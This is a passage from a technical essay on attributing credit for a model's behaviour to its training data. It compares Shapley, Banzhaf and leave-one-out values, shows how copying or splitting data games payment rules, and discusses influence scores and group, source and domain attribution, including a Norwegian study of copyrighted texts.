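| Banzhaf, each | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Removing all three | 1 | 1 |

Neither the Shapley values nor the Banzhaf values differ between the two cases. Someone who sees only three scores of 1/3 can't tell whether deleting one document would remove the answer or leave it unchanged. Leave-one-out separates the two cases, but its credits add up to 0 in one and 3 in the other, although the total to divide is 1. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds the same pattern in payments to data sellers: leave-one-out pays less than the Shapley value for similar contributions and more for jointly necessary ones.

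### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes, each enough on its own. Such outcomes are a standard problem for the simple counterfactual test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters passes the test, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter passes, so the victory seems to have no cause.

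Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of causation repairs the test by allowing other facts to vary. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and B depends on A under some contingency, meaning some change to the other facts. If any five voters in the 11–0 election had switched sides, each of the other six votes would have been decisive, so all eleven votes are causes. Each of the three copies is also a cause of the model's answer, because the answer would depend on it if the other two were missing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this account with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each copy passes this test because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

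Chockler and Halpern turn the account into a number. A's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on A, or 0 if A is not a cause. A voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in the 6–5 election. One of three copies has a responsibility of 1/3, because we have to remove the other two before the outcome depends on it, so k = 2.

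This matches the Shapley value, but only by coincidence. If all three documents are needed, removing any one changes the outcome, so k = 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, each vote has a responsibility of 1/6 but a Shapley value of 1/11. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, because they measure how close each cause came to being decisive.

A second example in the same paper shows that the subset function v leaves out the intermediate steps that lead to an outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Both throws count as causes if we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, but only Suzy's does if we also record which rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Pearl require that the outcome would still occur if we put any intermediate step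 back to its actual value, and Billy's throw fails this test because his rock never actually hit the bottle. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

Something similar can happen in training if a model learns the answer from the first copy it trains on and the other two then leave its weights almost unchanged. If we take these training steps into account, the first copy is the only cause in that run. But v depends only on which copies were present, so it doesn't distinguish the first copy from the other two. If the training program shuffles the data for each run, each copy comes first in a third of the runs. So if we give the first copy all the credit in each run and average over runs, we get the Shapley value.

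### Copying pays

Suppose sources A and B each supply one copy of the same document, and a developer pays them by Shapley value. Each receives half. If B submits k copies instead of one, there are k + 1 identical documents with equal values, so B receives

k/(k + 1).

That share is two thirds with two copies and 90% with nine, although the model has learned nothing new. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) uses the two-copy case to argue that Shapley's notion of fairness is not enough for goods that anyone can duplicate for free.

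In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove a general version. They assume that data have diminishing returns and that extra copies of the same data add nothing. Under the Shapley rule, the total credit of a contributor who copies their own data never falls as they add copies, and it approaches the value their data would have alone. Under the Banzhaf rule, the first extra copy leaves the total unchanged, and further copies drive it towards zero.

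For example, suppose a source's data add 3 when used alone, 2 on average alongside one of two other sources, and 1 alongside both. The source's Shapley value is 2. Its total credit rises to 2.33 with one extra copy of its data and 2.5 with two, and approaches 3 as more copies are added. Under the Banzhaf rule, its total is 2 with no extra copies or one, and 1.5 with two.

A source can gain as much credit by splitting its data across accounts as by copying it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two sources whose data are useful only together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one source splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, there are three necessary contributors with 1/3 each, and the source that split its data receives 2/3. With k accounts, its share is k/(k + 1), the same as for copying,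 but there are no duplicates to detect.

### Rules that resist copying

The next table compares several rules when A and B hold the same document and B then submits a second copy. The total value of the answer is 1.

| Rule | A and B before | A and B after | Total paid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 |
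| Robust Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/12, 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Original first, copies after | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Han and colleagues proposed robust Shapley, which puts less weight on small subsets, where a copy is most likely to be the only copy present. The similarity penalty comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who multiply each Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the sum of the item's similarities to all other items. The table uses λ = log 2, the value in their theorem, so each identical copy halves the credit given to every other copy.

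Under Banzhaf, Robust Shapley and the penalty, B gains nothing by copying, but A loses half or more of its payment. In *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) note that a spiteful seller could accept a smaller income to hurt a competitor this way, and that the penalty leaves some revenue unpaid. The penalty also applies to honest sources that collected the same information independently.

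Scaling all payments up until they add to 1 removes the shortfall but brings back the original problem when the documents are identical. Any rule that treats the k + 1 documents equally and pays out the full amount must give each 1/(k + 1), so B gets k/(k + 1). In this case, scaled Banzhaf values are no more resistant to copying than Shapley values. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both resist copying and pay out everything if the sellers are anonymous.

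The last rule in the table avoids this dilemma by using records of where data came from. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, show that if someone copies every dataset once, the Shapley rule gives the copies half the total value. Their alternative puts the contributions into ordered groups and evaluates each group with all earlier groups included. A copy then gets credit only for what it adds to the original, which is nothing in this example.

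The ordered rule can give identical datasets different credit when they are used at different stages of training. Suppose one supplier's dataset improves the initial model by 5 points, and a second supplier's identical dataset later adds 1 more. The ordered rule credits the first supplier with 5 points and the second with 1. If the second dataset would also have added 5 points to the initial model, the Shapley rule would credit each supplier with 3.

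All of this depends on trustworthy records, such as timestamps and processing logs. Without a record that one document came from another, Zheng and colleagues' method treats the two as equals and divides their credit by the Shapley rule. A copier who hides the source can therefore still receive k/(k + 1) of the credit.

Burnat and Davidson detect copies by their content instead. They combine near-identical examples into a cluster, calculate one value for the cluster and divide it among the owners. In a simulated market with eight suppliers, one supplier submitted near-duplicates of its own data under several accounts. Its total payment was 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley rule, but 0.96 times with clustering. When the supplier split its data between three accounts without duplicating anything, it received 1.61 times the honest amount even with clustering.

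Wrongly merging unrelated examples can be worse than having no protection. When the simulated detector wrongly linked them 40% of the time, and each account in a cluster received an equal share, the attack multiplied the supplier's payment by 2.46. Equal shares fail even when the detector makes no mistakes. If A has one account in a cluster and B opens k, B again receives k/(k + 1). A market must therefore know who owns which account, or have another reliable way to count each owner's original contributions.

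Other proposals protect against copying only in special settings. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market that resists copying, but Falconer and colleagues object that every seller in it must also have its own prediction task. Their own method covers input features in regression, such as wind measurements from different sites, rather than training documents. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) protects against splitting data between shell companies, but describes copying another group's valuable data as an open problem for general measurements.

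### Repeated text in real training data

Duplicates also arise without any attempt to manipulate payments, because websites republish news stories, licences and product descriptions. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) analyses a dataset in which about 38,000 of 2.01 million examples (1.9%) had at least one near-duplicate. This rate is a poor guide to current training collections, because it depends on the sources, the filtering and how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates.

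Studies of what models can reproduce generally find that models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Counterfactual memorisation instead measures how much better models do on a text when it was in their training data. Researchers estimate it by training many models on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did for images. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 models in which the texts with high scores were generally unconventional, such as tables, lists, multilingual text and passages in capital letters.

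Among the examples with near-duplicates, the correlation between the counterfactual score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39, probably because models trained without one copy were often trained on another. If one copy is enough for a model to learn a text and each subset contains a random half of the data, each of the text's n copies scores 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is its Banzhaf value. The copies of a heavily duplicated text can therefore score almost zero, even though a model trained on all the data would have learned it.

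A model may also memorise a text only after several exposures. The table compares the scores when one copy is enough with those when it takes at least three, again for random halves of the data.

| Copies in the full data | Score if one is enough | Score if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

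When the model needs three copies to learn a text, the score rises and then falls as copies are added. A low score can therefore mean either that the model never learned the text or that it had plenty of copies to learn from. Checking whether the full model can reproduce the text shows which is the case.

The need for repetition also weakens the theory of copying. Han and colleagues assume that a second copy adds nothing, but here the second and third copies make the model memorise the text. A supplier who provided them changed the model, whether or not anyone wanted that change.

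Deduplication reduces literal repetition but leaves many substitutes. Deduplication programs often look for long shared sequences of words. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1931" share no sequence longer than two words, but a model could learn the date from either. Removing every exact copy of the first sentence might have no effect on the model's answer, and each remaining paraphrase could still have a leave-one-out effect of zero.

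Comparing numerical representations of the texts can catch more paraphrases, but it is hard to choose how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. In Burnat and Davidson's experiments, cosine similarity thresholds of 0.90 or more protected a market for images. For news articles, thresholds of 0.95 or more failed because near-duplicates fell below them. The experiments created these near-duplicates by adding a little random noise to the representations, so the test probably understates how much real paraphrasing can change a text's representation.

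A looser threshold can group similar sentences that support different answers, such as one that dates the bridge to 1931 and one that dates it to 1937. Two documents can also be redundant for one question but not for another, for example if both give the bridge's date but only one names its designer. A single list of duplicates therefore can't determine credit for every output.

Making small changes to copies doesn't necessarily get a copier much more credit. Han and colleagues show that if each altered copy adds at most ε once another copy is present, and is worth as much as the original to everyone else, then altering k + 1 copies raises their total credit by at most (k + 1)ε. So a rule that resists exact copying also resists light rewriting, provided the rewriting adds little value. The bound doesn't protect a system that recognises copies only by their wording.

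### Why every copy gets a similar gradient score

For a given trained model and measurement, an influence function depends on a training example only through that example's gradient. Identical documents have identical gradients, so they get identical scores, and near-duplicates usually get similar ones. A document's score is nonzero as long as further training on it would change the model in a way that affects the measurement. The score doesn't account for whether another copy could take the document's place.

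This can overcount, for example in a model with one weight, θ, that starts at 0. Each copy of a document moves θ halfway towards 1, and the measurement is θ. Training on three copies gives 0.5, then 0.75 and finally 0.875. Removing all three therefore lowers the result by 0.875, while removing any one lowers it by 0.125.

| Score | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
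| Gradient at the start of training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient just before each step | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Shapley | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.875 |

At the start of training, each copy could move θ by 0.5, so a score based on the initial gradient gives each of the three copies 0.5. These scores add up to 1.5, which is almost twice the true group effect and more than θ could ever gain. TracIn can make this error if it uses a checkpoint saved before the model learned from any of the copies. Measuring each copy's gradient just before the training step on that copy gives the right total, but the first copy gets most of the credit only because it came first.

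Unrolled differentiation makes the opposite error. It correctly predicts the effect of removing any one copy, but its scores add up to less than half of the group effect, much as happens with the masked pairs in linear regression. No fixed score can be right in every case, because a copy contributes 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 depending on how many other copies are present.

Equal scores for copies can also mislead someone who reads only the top of a ranking, because ten copies of one press release could fill the top ten places and look like ten independent sources for a claim. If a developer pays sources by the sum of their documents' positive scores, nine copies earn nine times as much as one, so B again receives k/(k + 1) of what the two sources get.

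### Necessity, contribution and payment

Leave-one-out correctly measures whether the model's behavior depended on a particular document. For example, three copies of a document can each score 0 because the model would behave the same if any one of them were removed. But a rights holder who wants a passage out of the model needs to know the effect of removing every copy and paraphrase together. Even perfectly measured leave-one-out scores can't show that.

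A document can contribute something the model used even if another document could have replaced it. We can measure this contribution with the degree of responsibility if we want to know how close the document came to being necessary, or with the Shapley value if the shares must add up to the whole effect. Shapley values are the same for substitutes and for jointly necessary documents, so it helps to report leave-one-out effects as well to tell these cases apart.

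Payment also depends on incentives and on facts about ownership. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a fixed sum among known contributors who can't change what counts as a contribution. If contributors can copy documents or open new accounts, the buyer needs either reliable records or a rule that leaves some money unpaid. Degrees of responsibility don't settle who deserves payment. Chockler and Halpern say moral responsibility requires considering intentions and alternative actions, which their definitions leave out.

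If A wrote a document and B copied it, the subset function v is the same as if both had written it independently. We therefore can't distinguish the author from the copier using any score calculated from v alone, however many models we train.

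## Are documents, sources and domains better units of credit?

The effect of removing every copy of a passage is a group effect, and group effects are often easier to measure than the effects of single examples. If m examples each shift the measurement by δ and their effects add up, removing all of them shifts it by mδ. The number of runs needed to detect a shift of δ is proportional to 1/δ², so detecting the group's effect takes 1/m² as many runs. For example, detecting an effect of σ/100 takes about 160,000 runs per arm, while detecting the combined effect of 100 such examples, which is σ, takes about 16 runs per arm.

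There are also fewer groups than examples. Testing 50,000 such examples one at a time would take 8 billion runs, while testing them in 500 groups of 100 would take about 8,000.

The gain is smaller when the members' effects differ in sign. If the signs are random, the group effect typically grows only as √m, so the 100 examples have a joint effect of about σ/10, which takes 1,600 runs to detect. Redundancy can remove the gain entirely. A group of any size has zero effect if data outside it can replace everything in it. A group that contains every copy of a page avoids this problem. The most useful groups therefore contain examples whose effects have the same sign and that could replace one another.

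### Pooling gradients by group

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that attribution to single examples "may be ill-defined", because removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change the model detectably. (A tiny average effect is still defined, but nobody could check it.) The paper proposes dividing the training set into groups and scoring each group as a unit.

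Influence functions normally require a separate gradient for every training example. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, one can instead add up the losses in each group and compute one gradient of the total, so N examples in k groups require k gradients instead of N. Computing a group's gradient takes about as long as computing one example's, provided the group fits in a single batch.

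For TracIn and for influence functions with a fixed Hessian, the score computed from a group's pooled gradient is the sum of its members' scores. Pooling saves time, but the score still ignores interactions between members. Some methods, including TRAK, estimate the curvature from products of gradients, so pooling can change their results. Two examples with gradients g and −g each add ggᵀ to the usual estimate, but their pooled gradient is zero and adds nothing. Ley and colleagues therefore recommend grouping examples with similar gradients.

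They compared groups of examples with similar gradients to random groups and to groups based on the raw inputs or the model's internal representations. In the highest-scoring random groups of 64, about half the examples had positive scores and half had negative ones, so much of the effect cancelled. The highest-scoring group of 64 with similar gradients contained only positive scores. When they removed the highest-scoring 1–20% of the data and retrained, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount whether the groups contained 1, 4, 16 or 64 examples. Grouping made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting.

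The next table shows test accuracy after the lowest-scoring 75% of the training data was discarded using TracIn. Each group contained 1,024 examples. QNLI is a language task with yes-or-no answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy, single scores | Accuracy, group scores | Time, single → group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.8% | 96.1% | 311 → 7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 87.5% | 492 → 35 seconds |
| QNLI | 46.4% | 83.3% | 1,043 → 100 seconds |

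Group scores did much better than single scores, but part of that lead comes from how poorly single scores did. On QNLI, pruning by single scores produced a model that was worse than guessing. The table also omits random pruning, a baseline that would show how much the group scores contributed.

Finding wrong labels is harder with large groups, which mix good labels with bad ones. With TracIn on MNIST, the detection score (0.5 is chance) was 0.637 for single examples, 0.650 for groups of 16 and 0.529 for groups of 256.

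*GUDA* (2026) applies the group approach to diffusion models, where a group is a whole class of pictures or an artistic style. To avoid retraining the model without each group, it uses unlearning, which changes the trained model to approximate one that was never trained on the group.

### Tokens

Smaller units are not always worse than larger ones for gradient scores. Summing estimated scores over a group adds each member's error, whereas the seed noise in a retraining experiment stays about the same however many examples we remove.

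Suppose a document has 500 tokens. Five of them state the relevant fact and score 10 each, while the other scores are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The document's total is then 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Totals for unrelated documents of the same length have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, so about 5.6% of them would outscore it. The five highest token scores separate the documents far better, because they average about 10 in the relevant document and 2.6 in an unrelated one.

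Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this kind of dilution in a language model with four billion weights. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer. One setting had 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of distractors that imitated the wording of the test questions. Ranking documents by the gradient dot product, averaged over all tokens, recovered 1% of the right documents. Averaging only each document's ten highest token scores recovered 30%.

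They also changed the loss used for the gradients. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is −log p and the alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradients are related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) ∇(negative log-odds).

When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is a hundred times smaller than that of the new loss, so the tokens that state the fact get almost no credit. The new loss alone raised recovery to 35%, and combining it with the ten highest tokens raised recovery to 100%.

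Changing the loss also helped on an existing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal, factual accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used the new loss, compared with 8% before. Selecting the top tokens mattered much less on this benchmark, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. How many tokens to keep depends on how widely the evidence is spread, and outside a controlled benchmark there are no known correct attributions to guide that choice.

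Tokens help locate evidence inside a document, but they are poor units of credit. A token's score is a local gradient and doesn't measure the effect of deleting the token, because the model processes each token together with the text before it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a token by the absolute difference in its log-probability between two updated versions of the model, so the score doesn't show whether the token helped or hurt.

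### Documents

A document is a more natural unit because people write documents and can remove them. But documents are small enough for redundancy to cause problems. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, without distractors, the share of correct documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. A keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

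One remedy is to define the group by what its members have in common. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every training sentence that showed a chosen grammatical pattern, such as "himself" or "herself" referring back to the subject, or that supported a chosen fact. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without these sentences. They attributed a behaviour to the removed sentences only if the full model got a test item right and the reduced model got it wrong. They then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences.

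On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but some lacked the target property. Retraining can therefore show that a group mattered even when the scores of its members only partly identify the group. The two models started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders, so some test items could pass the check because of training randomness alone.

The same paper describes a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that used influence scores to look for evidence outside such groups. Removing the most influential of the sentences that a grammar filter had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So a group that contains every direct example of a pattern can still exclude other sentences that help a model learn it.

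### Sources

A source, such as a publisher or a collection of books, can be large enough for a few training runs to show its effect. In late 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked to be compensated for the use of their texts in language models. The Ministry of Culture then told the National Library to measure what those texts contribute. For the resulting study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used 270,000 GPU-hours to train 17 models with seven billion weights each.

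The base model trained on 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' protected books and newspapers, while the extended model trained on 82 billion words that included them. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its data about three times and the extended model about twice. Nine more models started from the finished base model and trained for another 10,000 steps on different parts of the protected text. The table shows the average change in performance on 28 Norwegian tasks.

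| Model | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Extended | +6.73% |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | +6.37% |
| Base, then nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Base, then fiction books | −1.40% |

The separate effects of newspapers and nonfiction books sum to a 9.59% gain, but training on both together gives only 6.52%. Nonfiction adds 3.22% if we count it first and 0.15% if we count it after newspapers. Splitting the joint gain by Shapley value gives newspapers 4.8% and nonfiction 1.7%. Part of the shortfall may come from fixing the number of training steps, since each source then got less training time in the combined run.

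The experiment has other weaknesses as a basis for payment. No model was trained for another 10,000 steps on the base text alone, so the gains in the last four rows include any benefit of longer training. The extended dataset has 42 billion more words than the base, but the protected books and newspapers account for only 26 billion of them. Much of the rest appears to be foreign-language text, which de la Rosa and colleagues added to keep the balance between languages. Each mixture also had only one run. By the formula for the number of runs, that is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 4σ. Since σ is unknown here, the gap of 0.15 points between the second and third rows could easily be noise.

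The benefit nearly disappeared when both core models started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that more data may bring diminishing returns whatever its quality, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar text. In the second case, the protected texts were redundant with data outside the experiment. The value of a source therefore depends on what other data and models the developer has.

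The project also removed a source for legal reasons, after some rights holders saw the results and objected to the planned release of the base models. The team took out the affected newspapers, about one billion words, and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. The newspapers may still have been useful to the old models, because the remaining 39 billion words could have supplied much the same information.

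Developers often test sources on a much smaller scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes short training runs on small models, in which half of the data comes from an established mixture and half from the new source. Such a large share makes the new source's effect easy to see, but the effect may be different at a smaller share. A source that helps at 50% may be too small to matter at 1%, and one that harms the model may be useful in small amounts.

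An approach that takes less compute is to combine influence scores for the documents in each source. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged these scores and compared each source's average with the effect of leaving that source out of a small model's training data. In several domains the rank correlation was negative. The experiments were preliminary and very small, so this is weak evidence against influence functions. Averaging may also have contributed to the negative correlations, because it ignores the size of a source. If one source has 1,000 documents that each contribute 0.001 and another has ten that each contribute 0.05, the first has the larger total (1 against 0.5) but an average fifty times smaller.

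### Domains

A domain is a broad category of training data, such as web pages, books or code. Training sets usually have few enough domains that regression can estimate the effect of each one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one such method, RegMix. The developer draws random mixtures of the domains, trains a small model on each mixture, and fits a function that predicts the loss from each domain's share of the mixture. The developer then uses this function to choose a mixture for a large model.

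*RegMix-D* (2026) illustrates how much computation domain-level methods can require. It divides the Pile, a large text collection, into 17 domains and trains 128 or 512 models with one million weights each to choose the data for a model with one billion weights. Using the loss throughout each small run, instead of only at the end, gave better results with 128 small models than RegMix achieved with 512.

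*LinMix* (2026) describes data mixing as linear attribution to domains. In the simplest version, the predicted loss is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, where x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d = 1.

Here xₖ is the share of domain k. Since the shares add up to 1, one domain's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Adding the same constant to every β raises the predicted loss of every mixture by that constant, so only differences between the coefficients matter when comparing mixtures. The effect of reducing a domain's share therefore depends on which domains replace it.

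Suppose the coefficients are 3.0 for web pages, 2.8 for books and 3.4 for code, and the mixture is 60% web pages, 20% books and 20% code. The predicted loss is 3.04. If we remove the books, the loss rises by 0.04 if web pages replace them, by 0.12 if code does, and by 0.06 if both expand in proportion. The value of books therefore depends on what replaces them, even though the model is linear and has no seed noise.

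The coefficients may also change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that as models get larger, the best mixture contains more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that mixture experiments fail to scale because of repetition. Suppose a domain makes up 1% of the available text but 20% of the chosen mixture. A small run that uses a hundredth as much text as is available doesn't need to repeat any of it, while a run that uses as much text as is available has to go through the domain 20 times. *LinMix* notes that the returns diminish after a few passes. The small runs would therefore overstate the domain's value to the large model.

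### The answer depends on the partition

Dividing the same data differently can change each source's credit. Suppose four documents state a fact, and the model learns it if it trains on at least three of them. Two of the documents come from source A, one comes from source B and one comes from source C. The value of learning the fact is 1.

| Units | Shapley, A | Shapley, B and C in total | Leave-one-out, A | Leave-one-out, B and C in total |
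|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four documents | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three sources | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two sources, after B and C merge | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Each document has a Shapley value of 1/4, so A's documents are worth 1/2 in total. As a single source, A is worth 2/3, because the model can't learn the fact without A but needs only one of B and C. If B and C merge, both remaining sources are necessary and A's share falls back to 1/2. The subset function for the four documents is the same in all three rows. Groups, like single examples, can be redundant or complementary, and Heidari and colleagues' datamodels of groups allow for this.

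Here A would lose by splitting into two accounts. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* proves that splitting raises a group's total on average if the items are random draws from one population and follow a common pattern in which the gain from each extra item falls more and more slowly as the dataset grows. The example with four documents doesn't fit this pattern, because the whole gain arrives with the third one.

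The same paper shows that the way data is partitioned can change how credit is shared. One experiment fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands and divided the credit for newly generated logos by Shapley value. Splitting the Google and Sprite sets each into groups of 20 and 10 raised both brands' total shares. Each then received more credit than Vodafone even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". In a test on medical data from 442 people, each of three age groups (young, middle-aged and old) ranked as the most valuable under at least one way of dividing the data.

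The paper's solution is to value a group by the sum of its members' individual Shapley values, as in the first row of the table. It proves that this is the only rule that meets its fairness conditions, one of which is that a group's value must not change when other data are regrouped. The sum can be estimated without first estimating every member's value. But the rule still needs an agreed smallest unit. If B's document counts as two items because it has two chapters, the shares can change again. The rule also requires measurements on subsets too small to train a language model. The paper pads these with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels, so the values depend partly on the filler.

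### What a group score hides

A score for a group doesn't show which of its members mattered. The newspapers in the Norwegian study contain almost 47 million documents. If a fund divided their credit by word count, it would pay the same rate for a sports result as for an investigation that no other paper carried. The negative score for fiction covers about 117,000 books, some of which may have helped. That score also depends on what is measured, since the model trained on fiction did especially well at producing varied text.

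*Topic Over Source* (2025) gives evidence of such differences within groups. Choosing the training mixture by topic produced better language models than choosing it by domain, because each domain combined more and less useful topics. Reducing only the share of entertainment raised average performance by 1.09%. A developer can use single-document scores to look for the important documents inside a group, but that brings back the noise that grouping was supposed to avoid.

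The people who choose the groups may also have a stake in the result. A developer who wants to show that no newspaper is essential can remove one newspaper at a time, while the others still cover the same events. A publishers' association can ask for all newspapers to be removed together. Both experiments could be done correctly and still give opposite impressions. In the Norwegian results, nonfiction authors would want their books counted before the newspapers, and newspaper publishers would want the reverse.

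Burnat and Davidson leave the choice between examples, documents, batches and files to the designer of the data market. A fee for each account can limit the reward for splitting a source across accounts. In their example of two sources that are useful only together, a second account adds 1/6 of the total payment to a source's share, and a third adds another 1/12. A fee of 1/10 of the total for each extra account would make a second account profitable but not a third. The fee wouldn't stop B and C from merging to raise their joint share, and it wouldn't limit how a developer draws the boundaries between domains.
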